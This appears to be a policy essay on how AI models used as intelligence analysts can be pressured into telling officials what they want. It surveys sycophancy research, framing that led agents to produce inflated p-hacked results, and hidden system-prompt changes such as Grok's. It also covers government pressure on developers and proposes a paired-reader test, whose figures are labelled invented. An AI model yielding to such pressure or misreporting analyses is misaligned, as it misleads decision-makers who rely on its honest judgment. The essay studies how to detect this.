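There is weak evidence that models have become steadier. In 2023, a plain "are you sure?" made ten models change 46 percent of their answers on average, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta and colleagues, 2026). In Huang and Zhang's experiment, a hedged challenge moved the most affected model by 22 points. The comparison is only rough because the tasks were different and the older figure has no baseline subtracted.

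Averages also obscure the cases that matter most to an intelligence agency. Disputes between agencies tend to be about close calls, so an average over easy questions would make a model look much safer than it is. Huang and Zhang asked each model the same question 21 times to see how settled its answer was. When the answers varied, a user's opinion moved the model about 40 points more than when all 21 agreed. On the ten dilemmas that were closest for Sonnet 5, the opinion moved it by 92 points.

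A model should sometimes change its answer when challenged. In arithmetic problems with known answers, Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when challenged, and it gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way without showing any work, and when the user stated an opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. *FIGS* (2026), a method for grading conversations, uses the standard that a model should revise its position for new facts or reasoning, but not because the user insists. That would also be a good rule for AI analysts responding to officials' questions.

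Models that interpret images can also yield to pressure, which matters for satellite imagery. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) describes tests in which users pressed five such models to abandon what an image showed. In the worst case, on medical slides after repeated pressure, the rate of sycophancy in the models' written reasoning reached 96 percent. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. On one task, however, restoring the reasoning a model had produced before the pressure began recovered most of the lost answers. The researchers present this as a diagnosis, not a defense, but an agency could borrow the idea by having a model record its analysis before telling it who is asking.

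### How officials could bend a model

The simplest way to put pressure on an AI analyst is through the wording of a question. Balani and Panda summarize a 2026 experiment in which Asher and colleagues asked two AI agents to analyze four political science datasets that showed little or no effect. When asked directly for significant results, the agents refused, calling it scientific misconduct. When the researchers presented the same search as a way to report uncertainty, the agents tried many versions of the analysis and produced inflated results. An official could unintentionally prompt the same behavior by asking for the highest plausible figure, such as the 500 tons of chemical agent in the 2002 estimate.

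Officials can also ask again until the answer suits them. Human analysts notice repeated requests and may complain. A model can answer fifty times in an afternoon, and the official need not disclose the other forty-nine answers. If each run has a 5 percent chance of giving the answer an official wants, fifty runs have a 92 percent chance of producing it at least once. Scientists have the same problem, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains. They normally guard against it by publishing their analysis plan before they collect data, but a researcher can try a plan on an existing model before publishing it. The paper proposes that researchers commit to a plan for the next model before that model exists. An intelligence agency can't wait for a new model, but it could log every run and tell readers how many gave the reported answer.

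Hidden instructions are harder to notice. Most AI systems place instructions called a system prompt before the user's question, and the user normally never sees them. In 2025, OpenAI changed its system prompts to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, and a similar change could make a model more sycophantic. In May 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said that its chatbot Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of an unauthorized change to its prompt. The public noticed because the result was absurd. An instruction to "give due weight to the adversary's record of deception" would look like sound tradecraft, but it might have made a model dismiss Iraq's accurate statement that the aluminum tubes were for rockets.

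Retraining could bias a model more deeply, even if nobody intended it. Policymakers already react to the reports they receive, and an agency that tuned its model on those reactions would repeat OpenAI's mistake with a few hundred powerful users in place of the public. If the agency instead trained the model on its own finished reports, the model would learn from whatever the agency's leaders had left in the archive. Retracting or revising 19 reports, as the CIA did in February 2026, would hardly affect a large model, but a longer purge could.

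### Pressure on the developer

A government can also put pressure on the company that makes the model. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to a White House fact sheet (2025), the order protects Americans from outputs in which ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion override accuracy. The order (Federal Register, 2025) cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures users requested. That was a real fault, and an agency is entitled to refuse a product that gets facts wrong.

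But the buyer decides what counts as neutral. The order names one ideology, which the administration opposes, and makes a supplier pay for removing its model if an agency cancels the contract for noncompliance. A developer could reasonably conclude that some answers are riskier for business than others and adjust its model's training without being asked. There appears to be no public evidence that this pressure has changed a model's answers to intelligence questions.

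Developers can show that they comply with the federal executive order on "woke AI" by disclosing system prompts and test results, which would help against hidden instructions. But the order allows exceptions for national security systems, as AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* notes. The models that intelligence agencies use could therefore be exempt from disclosure, even though it would be most useful there.

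The dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons was harsher. The Defense Department wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. That label, previously used for foreign adversaries, required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The designation threatened a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

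The Pentagon argued that private suppliers should not dictate how the military uses what it has bought. It also said that Anthropic might keep secret access to its models after delivery, and that officials could not trust a company so hostile in the press to protect the models' integrity. Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told the court AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them like hardware. Anthropic called the government's actions an unlawful campaign of retaliation for its public position.

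On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic, writing that the department was free to choose another supplier but had illegally punished the company for its criticism. She found that Anthropic had no backdoor into models on national security systems. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also pointed out that days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. NPR expected the government to fight the ruling. At the time of NPR's report, a second, narrower case was pending in a Washington appeals court.

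The dispute was about permitted uses, and nothing in these accounts suggests that officials asked Anthropic to change what Claude concludes. But other developers watched the case, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action. A company that has seen a competitor lose federal business for refusing one demand may be quicker to accept the next, and that demand could be about a model's answers. The ruling makes the most extreme penalties less likely, but an agency can still quietly buy from another company.

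The government's worry about opaque models is also legitimate in general, because a developer could slant a model toward its own politics and an agency would struggle to detect it. But Congress would also struggle to detect whether the Pentagon had tampered with a model.

### Compared with a human analyst

Having no career to lose protects a model less than one might expect. The models in Allen and Peterson's experiment shifted even though they had nothing to gain.

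A model also can't resign, leak or testify. Much of what the public knows about Curveball comes from CIA officers who later described their objections to investigators and journalists. A model whose instructions had changed would not remember working under the old ones, and even if it did, it could not contact a congressional committee.

Scale is the largest difference. In 2002 an official who wanted a unanimous estimate would have had to win over analysts in several agencies. If they had all drafted with the same model, one administrator could have shifted every draft by changing a sentence in the model's instructions. OpenAI's faulty update went out to a service that 500 million people used each week.

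The Iraq inquiries had to rely on analysts' own accounts of whether pressure had changed their judgment. With an AI analyst, an investigator can rerun the analysis without the pressure if the agency has kept a copy of the model, its instructions and the evidence it read.

### The same file for two readers

An agency can use that advantage before a scandal as well as after one. It gives the model the same evidence file and the same question twice, with no memory carried over, and changes only one sentence about what the reader hopes to find. No one could do this with a human analyst, who would remember the first reading. The result is a single number:

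Shift = (probability given to a reader who wants "yes") − (probability given to a reader who wants "no")

A model that responds only to evidence has a shift of zero. The table gives an example using a file of reports about a fictional country that may be building centrifuges. All the numbers are invented, and each represents an average over 100 runs.

| Model | Reader wants "yes" | No stated preference | Reader wants "no" | Shift |
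|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 55% | 48% | 24 points |
| B | 56% | 55% | 55% | 1 point |
| C | 91% | 90% | 90% | 1 point |

Model A would tell one policymaker that centrifuges are likely and another that the evidence is evenly balanced. It shifts its answer more for a reader who wants to find a threat (17 points) than for one who doesn't (7 points), as the middle column shows.

Repeated runs are needed because a model's answers vary by chance. If single answers typically differ from their average by 15 points, the standard error of a shift based on 100 runs per reader is 15 × √(2/100), or about 2 points. Model A's shift is then far too large to be due to chance, but the other models' shifts could easily be.

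The agency should use many files, including plenty that could reasonably be judged either way, because Huang and Zhang found the largest effects in such cases. It should also report the size of each shift, not only the average. Balani and Panda's model sometimes moved away from what the user wanted, and a model that moves 20 points toward the reader's preferred answer on one file and 20 points away from it on another would average zero. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends other controls that suit this test, such as varying the order of the material and measuring accuracy separately from agreement.

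### What the test would miss

Model C passes the test but may be the worst of the three. If the evidence supports a probability of 55 percent, Model C is overconfident with every reader, and the test misses this because subtracting one answer from the other cancels the error they share. The agencies' assumption about Iraq was this kind of error. A model that shared it would probably have told both a hawk and a skeptic that Saddam had chemical weapons. Evaluators can detect such a bias only by asking the model questions with known answers.

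The effects of hidden instructions and retraining can go undetected in the same way. A system prompt that favors "yes" raises both probabilities and may leave the difference between them unchanged. To catch this, the agency needs to keep its files and rerun them after every change to the model or its instructions. If the answer for a neutral reader rises from 55 to 70 percent on identical evidence, someone should have to explain why.

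A model may also infer what readers want without being told. For example, a model with access to the news could have inferred Vice President Cheney's hopes from his speech of August 2002. The agency could test for this by changing the reader's name or office instead of the stated preference. It should also check the wording, because the language around a probability can become more alarming while the probability stays the same.

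The test also doesn't check how the evidence in the file was collected. If collectors look mainly for signs of weapons, as they did in Iraq, a model with a shift of zero will still faithfully summarize one-sided evidence.

Leaders who want a particular answer have little reason to look for any of this. So the intelligence agencies' ombudsman, or another official those leaders cannot dismiss, would need the authority to run the test on the model analysts use, with its real instructions, and to send the results to Congress.
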